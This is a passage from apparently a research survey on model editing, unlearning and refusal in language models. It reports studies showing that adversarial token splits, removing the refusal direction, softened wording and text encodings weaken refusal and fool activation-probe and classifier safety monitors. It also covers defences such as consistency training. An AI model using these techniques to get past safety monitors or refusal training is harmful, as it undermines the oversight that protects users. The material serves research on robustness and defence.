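An edit can also produce its target answer on prompts where it should have no effect. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, used nine editing methods to change facts such as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, from French to English. They then added "not" to the end of the prompt, making it "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The edited models often still continued with "English".

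In a second test, the model had to judge whether "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true or false. After a successful edit, the right answer is always "true". Here are the results for MEMIT on four datasets, after 2,000 edits.

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B: new answer after "is" | Llama 3 8B: new answer after "is not" | Qwen2.5 7B: new answer after "is" | Qwen2.5 7B: correct on true-or-false |
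|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98% | 69% | 93% | 37% |
| ZsRE | 96% | 87% | 97% | 49% |
| MQuAKE | 97% | 60% | 70% | 15% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 78% | 6% | 58% | 14% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that edits use a shortcut from the name to the target word and bypass the meaning of the sentence. They found that an edit computed from a negated sentence, containing "is not English", still usually led the model to output "English" after "is".

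This is unsurprising given where the edit is made. "Not" comes after "Darrieux", so the key at the name is the same with or without it, and the edited layer adds the same vector in both cases. The optimiser chose this vector mainly to make "English" likely, and that goal doesn't require the vector to represent a mother tongue that later layers could negate. The British-related answers about Marco Reus's wife may have the same cause.

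However, Liu and colleagues overstate the result when they write that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets. On Wiki-CounterFact, the edited Llama 3 8B continued "is not" with the new answer in only 4% to 8% of cases. Unedited language models can also handle negation badly, so these scores need to be compared with how often an unedited model continues "is not" with the old answer.

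The true-or-false scores need a similar baseline, because a model that tends to answer "false" would do badly whatever it had learned. Even so, 37% is below the 50% expected from coin-flipping. In many cases Qwen2.5 must have completed the sentence with the new answer and then failed to label it true.

### Telling the failures apart

If an edited model gives the old answer when the prompt is reworded, the edit might have missed a place where the model stores the fact. If it gives the new answer even after "is not", the edit reached the model's output but made too crude a change. Both results count against the edit, but moving it to a better-traced layer would not fix the second problem unless the optimisation objective also improved.

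If an edited model gives the old answer to a reworded prompt, the experimenter can rerun the prompt with the key used to compute the edit patched in at the edited layer. If the model then gives the new answer, the rewording had failed to retrieve the inserted fact, as with "China" at the start of a prompt. If it still gives the old answer, other components are supplying it, and the experimenter can find them by switching components off one at a time. Running a prompt that doesn't contain the old answer would then show whether those components recall the fact or copy it from the prompt.

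To test whether an edit also produces the new answer where it doesn't belong, the experimenter can keep the name and ask about something unrelated, such as Danielle Darrieux's profession. If "English" becomes more likely there too, the edit has mostly tied the word to her name. The same check is useful when an edit seems to carry over perfectly to every paraphrase, because a vector that makes "English" more likely after any mention of Darrieux would pass every paraphrase test.

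## Unlearning tests with reworded questions

An edit succeeds if the new answer scores higher than the old one. *Unlearning* is harder because it aims to remove content, such as private data or hazardous knowledge, from a trained model without harming its other abilities. Ideally, the model would end up as if it had never seen the content. Retraining it without that content would achieve this but costs too much, so researchers alter the existing model instead.

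Some methods train the whole model to stop producing the content. *Localized* methods first choose a site and change only the weights there. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, write each training step of such a method as

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, P_S\, u_k.$$

Here $\theta_k$ are the weights after $k$ steps, $u_k$ is the direction in which the unlearning objective would move all the weights, and $\eta$ is the step size. $P_S$ sets the change to zero outside the site $S$.

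Suppose a researcher wants a model to forget that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The model might reach that answer through its middle MLPs, through attention heads or from a hint such as "downtown", and different questions might use different routes. An edit that gives the model a new answer only has to outweigh these routes, but removal requires all of them to fail. Removal has therefore failed if even one wording brings the answer back, and researchers can't prove it succeeded by testing many wordings, because one they didn't try might still work.

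The theory of keys gives one reason why unlearning may work less well on reworded questions. If a rewording has a different key, it would receive only part of a change meant to suppress the answer. But the theory is exact only for a ROME-style update to one matrix, and most unlearning methods change many matrices over many steps.

### Blocking the lookup or blocking the answer

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested whether it matters which stage of recall an unlearning method changes. They used Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and 1,567 athletes who each play basketball, baseball or football. To find where the models look up an athlete's sport, they trained probes to read the sport from the activations at each layer. The probes' accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma 7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so they treated the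 MLPs in those layers as the lookup site.

They compared this site with the components chosen by causal tracing and by attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching. Both methods score a component by its effect on the final answer. In Gemma 7B, both methods mostly selected later MLPs, which probably help turn a sport the model has already retrieved into the next word. In Gemma 2 9B, causal tracing also selected some of the lookup layers.

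The team then trained each site to stop the model from naming basketball as the sport of basketball players. The original prompt had the form "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". The reworded test was a multiple-choice question with four sports. The table shows how often the model still gave the right answer.

| Weights changed | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
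| Site from causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Site from attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

With attribution patching, the removal depended most clearly on the wording. After the removal, the model never named basketball on the prompt used in training, but it chose the right sport in more than three quarters of the multiple-choice questions.

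The table is better evidence against the two sites found from the output than for the lookup site. Training all the MLPs or the whole model also brought multiple-choice accuracy to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four sports.

The random components are a poor control here because the model still answered 95% of the original prompts correctly, so it had unlearned almost nothing. Guo and colleagues tuned the training settings for causal tracing, the lookup site and the whole model, then reused the causal tracing settings for the random components. A site can look unimportant because the change made there was poorly optimised, as Wang and Veitch found with truthfulness.

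A model could also pass this test by avoiding the word "basketball", because basketball was the right answer for every athlete to be forgotten and for none of the others. That might explain why the model scored below chance after edits at the lookup site. A second experiment prevented this by giving 16 or 64 athletes a randomly chosen wrong sport. Edits at the lookup site again carried over best to multiple choice, beating edits at the other sites by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new sport. This is strong evidence that the site matters for replacing facts, but the experiment didn't test removing them.

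The sites differed much less on ordinary paraphrases. Guo and colleagues also edited CounterFact facts by switching off weights, which let them compare sites with the same number of weights altered. They found no significant differences between the sites on paraphrased prompts. The lookup site's advantage therefore appears mainly when the question's format changes.

Probes suggest why. After an edit at the sites found from the output, a probe could still read an athlete's original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. This is partly inevitable, since changing a late layer can't alter earlier activations, but it leaves the sport available to whatever later components the model uses for multiple choice. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) similarly reports that unlearning worked poorly when the researchers changed only the last two layers, even though the gradients there were large.

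### Reworded and translated questions

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested a much wider range of wordings. It applied two unlearning methods, LLMU and RMU, to Zephyr 7B and Llama 3 8B. LLMU trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely. RMU pushes the activations at one layer towards a random vector whenever the unwanted subject comes up. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies RMU as a localized method.

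The content was either general biology or the hazardous knowledge covered by WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology and cybersecurity. Doshi and Stickland asked the questions in their original form, then with changes such as simpler vocabulary, translation into other languages, or solved questions from another subject placed before them. The results below are for Llama 3 8B and include the highest score that any of these changes produced.

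| Questions and method | Before unlearning | After, original form | After, most successful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 39.6% |
| Biology, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 37.6% |
| WMDP biology, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% |
| WMDP biology, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3% |
| WMDP cybersecurity, LLMU | 46.6% | 1.0% | 17.8% |
| WMDP cybersecurity, RMU | 46.6% | 6.0% | 16.4% |

The paper's headline increase of up to 1,750% is a rise in accuracy from 1.0% to 17.8%. Both accuracies are below the 25% that a model could get by guessing. Across both models, accuracy exceeded 30% in only three of the twelve cases.

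A score far below chance means that the model often gives no valid answer, so Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on only the questions it answered. For LLMU on WMDP biology, this was 59.4% with the original questions and 48.6% with the most successful change. Dividing overall accuracy by these figures implies that the model answered about 5% of the original questions and 77% of the changed ones. The change mostly got the model to answer again, and its answers were right far more often than guesses would be. The model still had knowledge that was missing from its output, much as when a model refuses a request.

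A model can do badly on every rewording in a test and still hold the content in its weights. After unlearning with RMU, Llama 3 8B got only 30% of its answers to the same questions right, in either form, which looks more like real removal. But when Doshi and Stickland trained the model further on ordinary web text, its accuracy returned to about the level before unlearning.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, examined the weights of two open models directly. They identified vectors that encode particular concepts and found that existing unlearning methods hardly changed them. The methods mostly suppressed the vectors' effect while the model was running. Deleting the vectors did remove the associated knowledge.

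Doshi and Stickland did not include a random-site control, so their results are evidence about whether content is gone, but not about where it was. They also don't show which feature of the wording mattered, because translating a question changes its language, tokens and length together. Retokenizing the original English question would isolate the effect of the token split, but Doshi and Stickland did not test this.

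The wording of the model's answer can also make test results misleading. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning", in which the usual scores fall almost to zero while the model restates the same information in different words. This happens because the scores compare the output with a reference answer.

Some unlearning still works when the questions are reworded. *Class Machine Unlearning for Complex Data via Concepts Inference and Data Poisoning* (2024) used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and trained models on answers in which asterisks replaced each author's name and the most important words. Afterwards, the models named the author in at most 2.5% of answers to the original questions and 0.5% of answers to paraphrased ones. This measures only whether the name appears, so an answer without the name could still give the author's birthplace.

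### Facts planted at a known site

With natural facts, researchers can't tell whether unlearning failed because they chose the wrong site or because the site doesn't matter. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by choosing where to store the facts themselves. They used TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons,

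$$\text{output} = \sum_i m_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is a fixed vector belonging to neuron $i$ and $m_i$ is how active that neuron is for the current input. Lee and colleagues first trained each model on the facts it should keep. They then taught it the facts it should later forget while changing only a random 10% of the vectors $v_i$. Finally, they ran the unlearning either on those same vectors or on a different random 10%.

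Targeting the right vectors instead of random ones made almost no difference. The main score measured the trade-off between forgetting some facts and keeping the others, and higher was better. With an unlearning method called NPO, Llama 3.1 scored 0.619 at the true site and 0.625 at the random one. Lee and colleagues tested four methods on both models with two scores each, and none of the 16 comparisons was close to statistically significant.

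The sum above shows how removal at the wrong site can work. If neuron 5 adds an unwanted vector, training can change neuron 9's vector to cancel it, provided both neurons are active for the same input. But a reworded question may activate neuron 5 without neuron 9, and nothing would then cancel the unwanted vector. Removal at the wrong site should therefore be more sensitive to wording than removal at the right site. Lee and colleagues' two scores don't separate original from reworded questions, so they can't be used to test this.

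Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, did include paraphrases. They trained OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own random 5% of the weights. They then tried to remove three of the groups' details from the models. The table shows the percentage of answer tokens that the models still predicted correctly, first for the original questions and then for the paraphrases.

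| Unlearning method | Weights it may change | Email addresses, 1B model | Birth cities, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Layers 4 to 8 | 63.2 / 63.6 | 46.5 / 47.1 |
| MemFlex | Modules chosen from gradients | 36.8 / 36.7 | 0.3 / 0.0 |
| SimNPO | Whole model | 17.7 / 18.0 | 4.4 / 6.5 |
| Gradient difference | The known site | 1.6 / 1.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Paraphrasing changed this percentage by at most 2.1 points for any method, across both models and four kinds of personal detail. AlphaEdit and MemFlex were no more likely to change the weights that held the details than to change other weights, and SimNPO was only slightly more likely to. Even so, MemFlex almost completely suppressed the birth cities in the 7B model with both wordings.

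This counts against the prediction that removal at the wrong site is fragile, but the paraphrases were probably an easy test. The models had learned the details from questions in several wordings, so a new wording may have been close to a familiar one. The standard format also puts the person's name before the question, so if the paraphrases kept that format, they left the activations at the name unchanged.

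Unlearning at the known site had other advantages. It lowered the 7B model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by at most 1.5 points, while SimNPO lowered it by between 25 and 31. The 1B and 7B models that had unlearned email addresses at the known site also output the fewest addresses after further training on other people's details. SimNPO did equally well on this test for phone and licence numbers. Boglioni and colleagues did not run gradient difference on a random set of weights of the same size, so they can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the site and how much from the method.

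Qian and colleagues planted facts in Qwen2.5 7B either in the model's own weights or in a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. They could identify very accurately where a fact was stored, but that was the better place to unlearn it for only 17 of 36 facts. Changing the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36, so if half of the facts were stored in each place, as the paired design suggests, the storage place and the better place to unlearn had to match for about half. The experiment shows that one kind of change can work better almost regardless of where a fact is stored.

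Qian and colleagues ran a second test with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on questions derived from TOFU. Choosing weights by where the facts seemed to be stored worked worse than choosing them at random. The weights that looked best also depended on the unlearning objective. Sets chosen for two similar objectives overlapped little, with a Jaccard index of 0.14.

### Why the results conflict

Guo and colleagues found that the site matters a great deal, while Lee and colleagues found that it hardly matters, but the two teams compared very different kinds of site. Guo and colleagues compared the lookup MLPs with the components that produce the answer. These do different jobs, mostly in different layers. Lee and colleagues' true and random sites were both scattered over the whole model, so each contained about a tenth of the vectors in a typical layer, including any layers that look up facts. Both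 results can be true if unlearning has to act at the right stage of recall but can use almost any neurons there.

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) supports this reading. It compares whole modules chosen by their causal effect with the same number of random modules. On WMDP, changing a small or moderate number of the chosen modules usually lowered accuracy much more than changing random ones. With larger numbers, the difference shrank in several cases, as one would expect if the random sets had begun to include modules from the right stage.

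The kind of knowledge may matter too. A model learns a famous athlete's sport from many texts in many forms, so it may have several ways to retrieve it. Lee and colleagues' models learned each invented fact in a short round of training on questions and answers. They may therefore have fewer ways to retrieve the fact, which would leave fewer for an edit at a badly chosen site to miss.

The tests also differed. Guo and colleagues saw the largest gaps on multiple-choice questions and no significant gaps on paraphrases when they compared equal numbers of altered weights. Boglioni and colleagues saw almost no effect of paraphrasing. A mild change of wording may be too weak to expose a poor site. If so, Lee and colleagues' null result might not hold with a different question format.

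One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could plant facts in the lookup layers and then unlearn them at three sites of equal size: the vectors holding the planted facts, other vectors in the same layers, and vectors in the late layers. They would tune the training for each site until unlearning worked equally well on the original questions, then compare the sites on paraphrases, translations, retokenized questions and multiple choice. If unlearning failed these tests only at the late site, the stage of recall would matter rather than the exact vectors. If it also failed at the other vectors in the lookup layers, cancelling a fact with neighbouring neurons would work only for the wording used in training.

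## Refusal and other safety behaviours under different token splits

After unlearning, Llama 3 8B often gave no valid answer to questions whose answers it still encoded. Safety training similarly aims to make a model refuse harmful requests that it can interpret. Researchers have located refusal in a direction in the residual stream rather than in a layer or a set of MLPs. Tools that steer or monitor a model often rely on that direction responding in the same way however a user writes the request.

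### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on a set $H$ of 128 harmful instructions and a set $N$ of 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average activation from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} h(x)$$

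Here $h(x)$ is the residual stream at one layer and one token position. A chat model's input ends with a few template tokens, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Arditi and colleagues computed $r$ at each of these tokens in every layer, then chose as the *refusal direction* the vector that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least. The template tokens are the same for every request, so researchers can measure the direction at the same token however the request is worded.

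Removing the refusal direction at every layer and token position mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Adding the direction works as long as later layers respond to it. But a monitor that flags requests whose activations point strongly along the direction works only if every harmful request activates it, whatever the wording. Steering that amplifies or removes the activation's existing component along the direction depends on the same assumption. An average over 128 ordinary, canonically tokenized instructions can't show that this assumption holds.

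The refusal direction is probably not unique either. *Minionese* (2026) summarises later evidence that a family of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports geometrically distinct directions for 11 sets of refusals, including safety refusals and refusals of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

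### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model might recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. To distinguish recognising harm from refusing, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. Activations at the last token of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last template token grouped by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a monitor called Latent Guard, intended to catch harmful requests that the model would answer.

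Zhao and colleagues also tested the harmfulness and refusal directions causally. After a harmless instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". They infer that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm.

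The second half of this test is weak because "No" is the kind of word a refusal contains. In a discussion under a post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the team suggested that the refusal direction may directly elicit such words. If so, it would push the model towards "No" regardless of the model's judgement. The result for the harmfulness direction doesn't have this problem.

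Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, confirmed in 15 models that the two positions carry different signals. On reworded prompts, however, Latent Guard at the last instruction token ranked prompts by harm less accurately than a simple word-frequency classifier in every model. Activation readings at the last template token caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model's own refusals caught 32% at the same false-alarm rate. But those readings largely followed the model's decision, so they would miss a harmful request that the model was fully willing to answer.

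Harmfulness readings at the last instruction token also depend on how the sentence ends. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the identity of this token explained the readings in 71 of 75 trained models. Some signal remained after correcting for it, so the readings reflected more than the sentence ending. Splitting the final word of a request changes its last token, and that alone could shift the reading.

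### Which splits matter

*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, by Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, is the most direct test of safety behaviour under different token splits. It starts with neutral sentences instead of harmful requests. Wolf and colleagues took 20 sentences and split one token at a time, at all 526 places where the vocabulary of OLMo 2 7B allows it. For each split they measured how much harder it became for the base model, the version without chat training, to predict a fixed continuation $y$:

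$$\Delta = \log P(y \mid \text{canonical}) - \log P(y \mid \text{split})$$

The median split lowered the continuation's log-probability by 0.11 nats, which reduces its probability by about 10%. In 39% of cases, the split made the continuation more likely. But splitting "river" into riv + er in "The river had carved a deep canyon over" lowered the log-probability by 4.02 nats, making the continuation about 56 times less likely. A researcher who tried one or two splits at random could easily conclude that splitting is harmless.

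The effect of a split is hard to predict. The choice of sentence and seven features of the split, such as the word's length and frequency, together explained only 21% of the variation. Wolf and colleagues then took 16 of the sentences and applied up to 20 splits to each. The prediction got worse in all 16, but at very different rates. Each additional split did more damage than the last in nine sentences and less in four. The number of added tokens is therefore only a rough measure of how disruptive a retokenization is.

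Chat training also changes which splits matter. OLMo 3 kept only about 10% of its base model's pattern of sensitivity to splits, and OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 kept 30% to 44%. The sweep therefore can't show which splits would disturb refusal in a chat model. It also doesn't show where in the model the damage occurs, though one plausible cause is that the early layers fail to combine the pieces of "river" into one word.

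### Refusal under random and adversarial splits

To study refusal, Wolf and colleagues used the chat version of OLMo 2 7B. They trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless requests at the last template token in the final layer, and a second probe to assign harmful requests to one of six topics. They trained both probes only on canonical tokenizations.

The probes were then tested on harmful requests with random token splits and with adversarial ones, which were selected because they weaken refusal. The random splits added as many tokens as the adversarial ones.

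| Tokenization of harmful requests | Refusal probe: correct | Topic probe: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random splits | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Adversarial splits | 31.7% | 58.7% |

More than half of the drop in the refusal probe's score already occurs with random splits. Adversarial splits lower that score much further, but they don't lower the topic probe's score any more than random splits do. Always guessing the most common topic would score 35% on the topic probe. The model evidently keeps much of the information about the request's topic while losing the signal to refuse it.

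Its behaviour changed in the same order. The model gave no unsafe responses to canonical requests, but did so in 23% of attempts with heavy random splitting and for 40% of requests with adversarial splits. An automated judge produced these figures and probably overcounted. In a manual check of earlier responses, only 39 of 56 that it had labelled unsafe complied with a harmful request.

The refusal probe is less independent of this behaviour than it looks, because the activation it reads also determines the first word of the reply. Mishra and colleagues found that readings at this token follow the model's decision. Splits selected to produce compliance should therefore lower the probe's score, regardless of what the model recognised about the request.

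Steering provides better evidence. Wolf and colleagues took the 80 requests for which adversarial splits had produced an unsafe response. They computed a refusal direction at layer 16 from canonical prompts and added it while the model generated its reply. With this direction added, the model refused 78.7% of the requests, and unsafe responses fell to 5%. Adding a random direction of the same size produced no refusals and left 92.5% of the responses unsafe.

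The later layers could therefore still turn the direction into a refusal, but the split requests had not activated it strongly enough. The steering result does not suggest that OLMo 2 computes refusal somewhere else when the tokens change, though a researcher who saw only the low probe score might have guessed that. The failure resembles the one with the edited fact about China, which stayed in GPT-2 XL's weights while a name at the start of the prompt failed to retrieve it.

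However, the result doesn't prove that losing this direction was the only effect of the splits. In an earlier run, adding the direction also made the model refuse 55% of harmless requests, so it can cause a refusal even when little in the request calls for one. These false refusals also make it unsuitable as a defence.

Wolf and colleagues argue that the refusal signal was absent, rather than rotated into another direction, because a newly fitted probe did no better. But they fitted the new probe to canonical prompts, as they had the first one. For the original model, this repeats the first fit, so the new probe could not have found a rotated signal.

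*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for a model's uncertainty failed on unfamiliar tasks, but probes trained on those tasks worked well, so the information was still there in a different form. For refusal, the equivalent test would be to train a probe on retokenized requests, both harmful and harmless. The scores in the table cover only harmful requests, so including harmless ones would also show whether splitting moves all requests towards the "harmless" side of the probe.

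All the probing and steering used this one model. Wolf and colleagues repeated the behavioural tests on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, where adversarial splits also weakened refusal.

### Consistency training

To make refusal less dependent on the split, Wolf and colleagues used *consistency training*. It fine-tunes a model to respond to a retokenized prompt as the original model responds to the canonical one. Let $t_c$ be the canonical prompt, $t_i$ a retokenized version and $y$ a reply written by the original model. One version of the method minimises

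$$\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\Big(P_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid t_c, y_{<j})\;\Big\|\;P_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid t_i, y_{<j})\Big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' predictions for the next token differ. Another version makes the residual streams match at the end of the prompt. Neither needs labels for which requests are harmful, because the original model's own replies supply the target.

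This training method changes the token splits only in the prompt. Wolf and colleagues prove that this leaves the lowest achievable loss unchanged, whereas splitting the replies at random raises it by the entropy of the splits. Models that they trained on retokenized replies also learned to produce non-canonical splits, and in one of these models 92% of the output tokens departed from the canonical split.

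The table shows the results for OLMo 2 7B, with adversarial splits chosen separately against each model.

| Training | Refusal probe: correct | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 40.0% |
| Matching predictions, harmless prompts only | 33.3% | 31.5% |
| Matching predictions, harmless and harmful prompts | 92.1% | 2.0% |
| Matching the residual stream, harmless and harmful prompts | 98.4% | 3.8% |

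A third version, which trained on the original model's chosen tokens instead of its full predictions, brought the probe to 79.4%. Wolf and colleagues had fitted the probe before this training, so its recovery shows that the refusal signal returned along its old direction and that the training made the existing site respond to more inputs.

Training had to include harmful prompts to improve the refusal probe much. Training on harmless prompts alone removed about three-quarters of the squared distance between the final-layer activations of retokenized and canonical harmful requests, but the probe barely improved. Two activations can therefore become much more alike overall and still differ in the direction that matters for a behaviour.

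The benefit extended to misspelled requests. Random character substitutions raised the original model's rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests from 0% to 19.5%. After consistency training on both harmful and harmless prompts, the rate with substitutions was at most 1%, although the training had included no misspellings. After training on harmless prompts only, it was 26.5%. This fits the idea that models process unusual splits somewhat like misspelled text.

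Training to match predictions also lowered OLMo 2's scores on three benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following by 3 to 5 percentage points, and Gemma 3 4B's by 9 to 23. Training to match the residual stream lowered Gemma's mathematics score by 54 points. Protection against other attacks was uneven. Training to match predictions made OLMo 2 more vulnerable to an attack that adds text to the prompt, while training to match the residual stream made it less vulnerable.

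### Monitors under changed wording

An attacker can use adversarial splits only where a system accepts token IDs directly, as open models do. Anyone can reword a request, so phrasing matters more for most deployed monitors. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports that developers now use activation probes in production. The tests below use research probes on open models, and production probes may behave differently.

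A probe trained to detect harmful prompts may learn their phrasing instead of their harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that separated harmful from harmless prompts with more than 98% accuracy. They then replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On one such set, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified only 20.6% of the altered prompts as harmless. When Wang and colleagues paraphrased the same harmless content, the figure rose to 96.0%, so the probe had evidently learned the style of the harmful examples.

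*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes clearly outperformed word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. These results show what the probes learned, but they don't rule out a better signal of harmfulness in the model.

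A monitor can also fail because its threshold doesn't suit the new wording. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a harmfulness score computed from attention in Llama 3.1 8B. They evaluated the score's ranking by the chance that a harmful prompt scores above a harmless one, and the fixed threshold by its F1 score.

| Prompts | Ranking | F1 at the original threshold |
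|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.985 | 0.925 |
| Paraphrased | 0.858 | 0.734 |
| Translated into French | 0.778 | 0.688 |

Both measures fell, but a new threshold recovered part of the loss on paraphrases. As an important control, Luo and colleagues changed both harmful and harmless prompts. The ranking measure stayed at 0.85 to 0.89 when they disguised only the harmful prompts with a simple text encoding, but fell to about 0.5, no better than chance, when they encoded both kinds, because the score had been detecting the encoding.

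Karne's experiment comes closest to changing only a request's phrasing. He wrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness, and language models and human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. He counted Gemma 4 31B as answering a request if it complied at least once in eight attempts, and he set each monitor to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

| Wording | Requests answered | Flagged by a linear probe | Flagged by Latent Guard |
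|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 340 | 43% | 44% |
| Direct | 71 | 79% | 72% |
| Blunt | 12 | 94% | 87% |

The monitors' signal was weakest for the wordings that the model was most willing to answer. Readings along both the harmfulness and refusal directions fell as the wording softened. Of the requests that the model refused when blunt but answered when softened, 86% received at least one harmful answer, so softer wording usually didn't make these requests harmless. Softening changes the words, tokens and length together, so the experiment can't show which of them weakened the signal.

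Karne tested explicitness more directly on Qwen3Guard, a separate model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. He gave it indirect requests that Gemma had answered and, without changing their text, added the average activation difference between blunt and indirect wording to the guard's activations. The share flagged as unsafe rose from 26% to 100%. A random direction had no effect, but a difference computed entirely from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, so the guard was treating bluntness itself as a sign of harm.

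*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares the refusal direction on multiple-choice and open-ended questions and finds that requiring a letter as the answer weakens refusal. An unlearning test that switches to multiple choice may therefore change a model's willingness to answer as well as its ability to recall the fact.

As with token splits, training on varied inputs helped. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, and it caught 98% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%. But it also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, because it had learned to associate indirect wording with harm. When he also trained it on harmless requests in all three wordings, false alarms on indirect ones fell to 1.1%, and it caught 89% of the harmful requests. He did not retrain the activation probes, so it is unknown whether the same data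 would make them less sensitive to wording.

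## The robustness checks that papers report

Karne's guard model became more reliable once he trained it on harmful and harmless requests in every wording. Researchers searching for a fact or a circuit also have to choose their prompts, and many add checks to show that the site they found doesn't depend on that choice. Each check rules out only some explanations, and a site can pass several even if no one has tested it on a second wording.

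### Filters on token count

A common precaution is to keep only prompts whose important words are single tokens. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) applied this filter to the answers in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They studied mixture-of-experts models, which have several MLPs called experts in each layer and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3 30B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, while Mixtral 8x7B has 8 and uses 2.

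The prompts came from CounterFact, for example "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with "Virginia" as the true answer and "Milan" as the false one. Lu and colleagues kept a prompt only if both answers were single tokens, the true answer led by at least 1 logit, and adding noise to the subject's name reduced that lead by at least 0.5. To collect 256 prompts per model, they screened 390 for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral.

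Keeping only prompts with single-token answers means that one comparison of logits covers the whole answer. But this filter does not apply to subjects, so "Virginia State Route 33" is averaged with much shorter names. Lu and colleagues avoid aligning these names by restoring activations only at the last token of the prompt, which every prompt has. Their results therefore concern how the answer forms at the end of the prompt, not where the model assembles or looks up the name.

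Filtering also changes the mix of facts. Of the 256 prompts kept for each model, 16 for Qwen3 and 26 for Mixtral are about someone's native language. This matters because the Qwen3 expert that Lu and colleagues singled out restored 1.39 logits on average for facts about where people worked, but only 0.02 for facts about genre. These averages cover only five and seven facts, respectively. Looser thresholds gave the same overall pattern on a mostly different set of prompts.

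Other studies filter the names. The standard IOI prompts use only names that are single tokens in GPT-2, such as Mary and John, so each mention of a name occupies exactly one position, which avoids the alignment problem. For a name that the tokenizer splits into three pieces, GPT-2 would also have to combine the pieces, detect that two mentions match, and write the name one token at a time. A search on single-token names can't find the components for those steps, so it doesn't support the claim that the resulting circuit copies names in general. Researchers could test how well the circuit generalises by running it on the names that the filter removed.

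### Clean and corrupted prompts of equal length

Causal tracing adds noise to a name, but a researcher can instead replace the name with a similar one that has the same number of tokens. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

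The MLPs at the last subject token showed a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but that peak was hardly visible with replacement. Across different band widths, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

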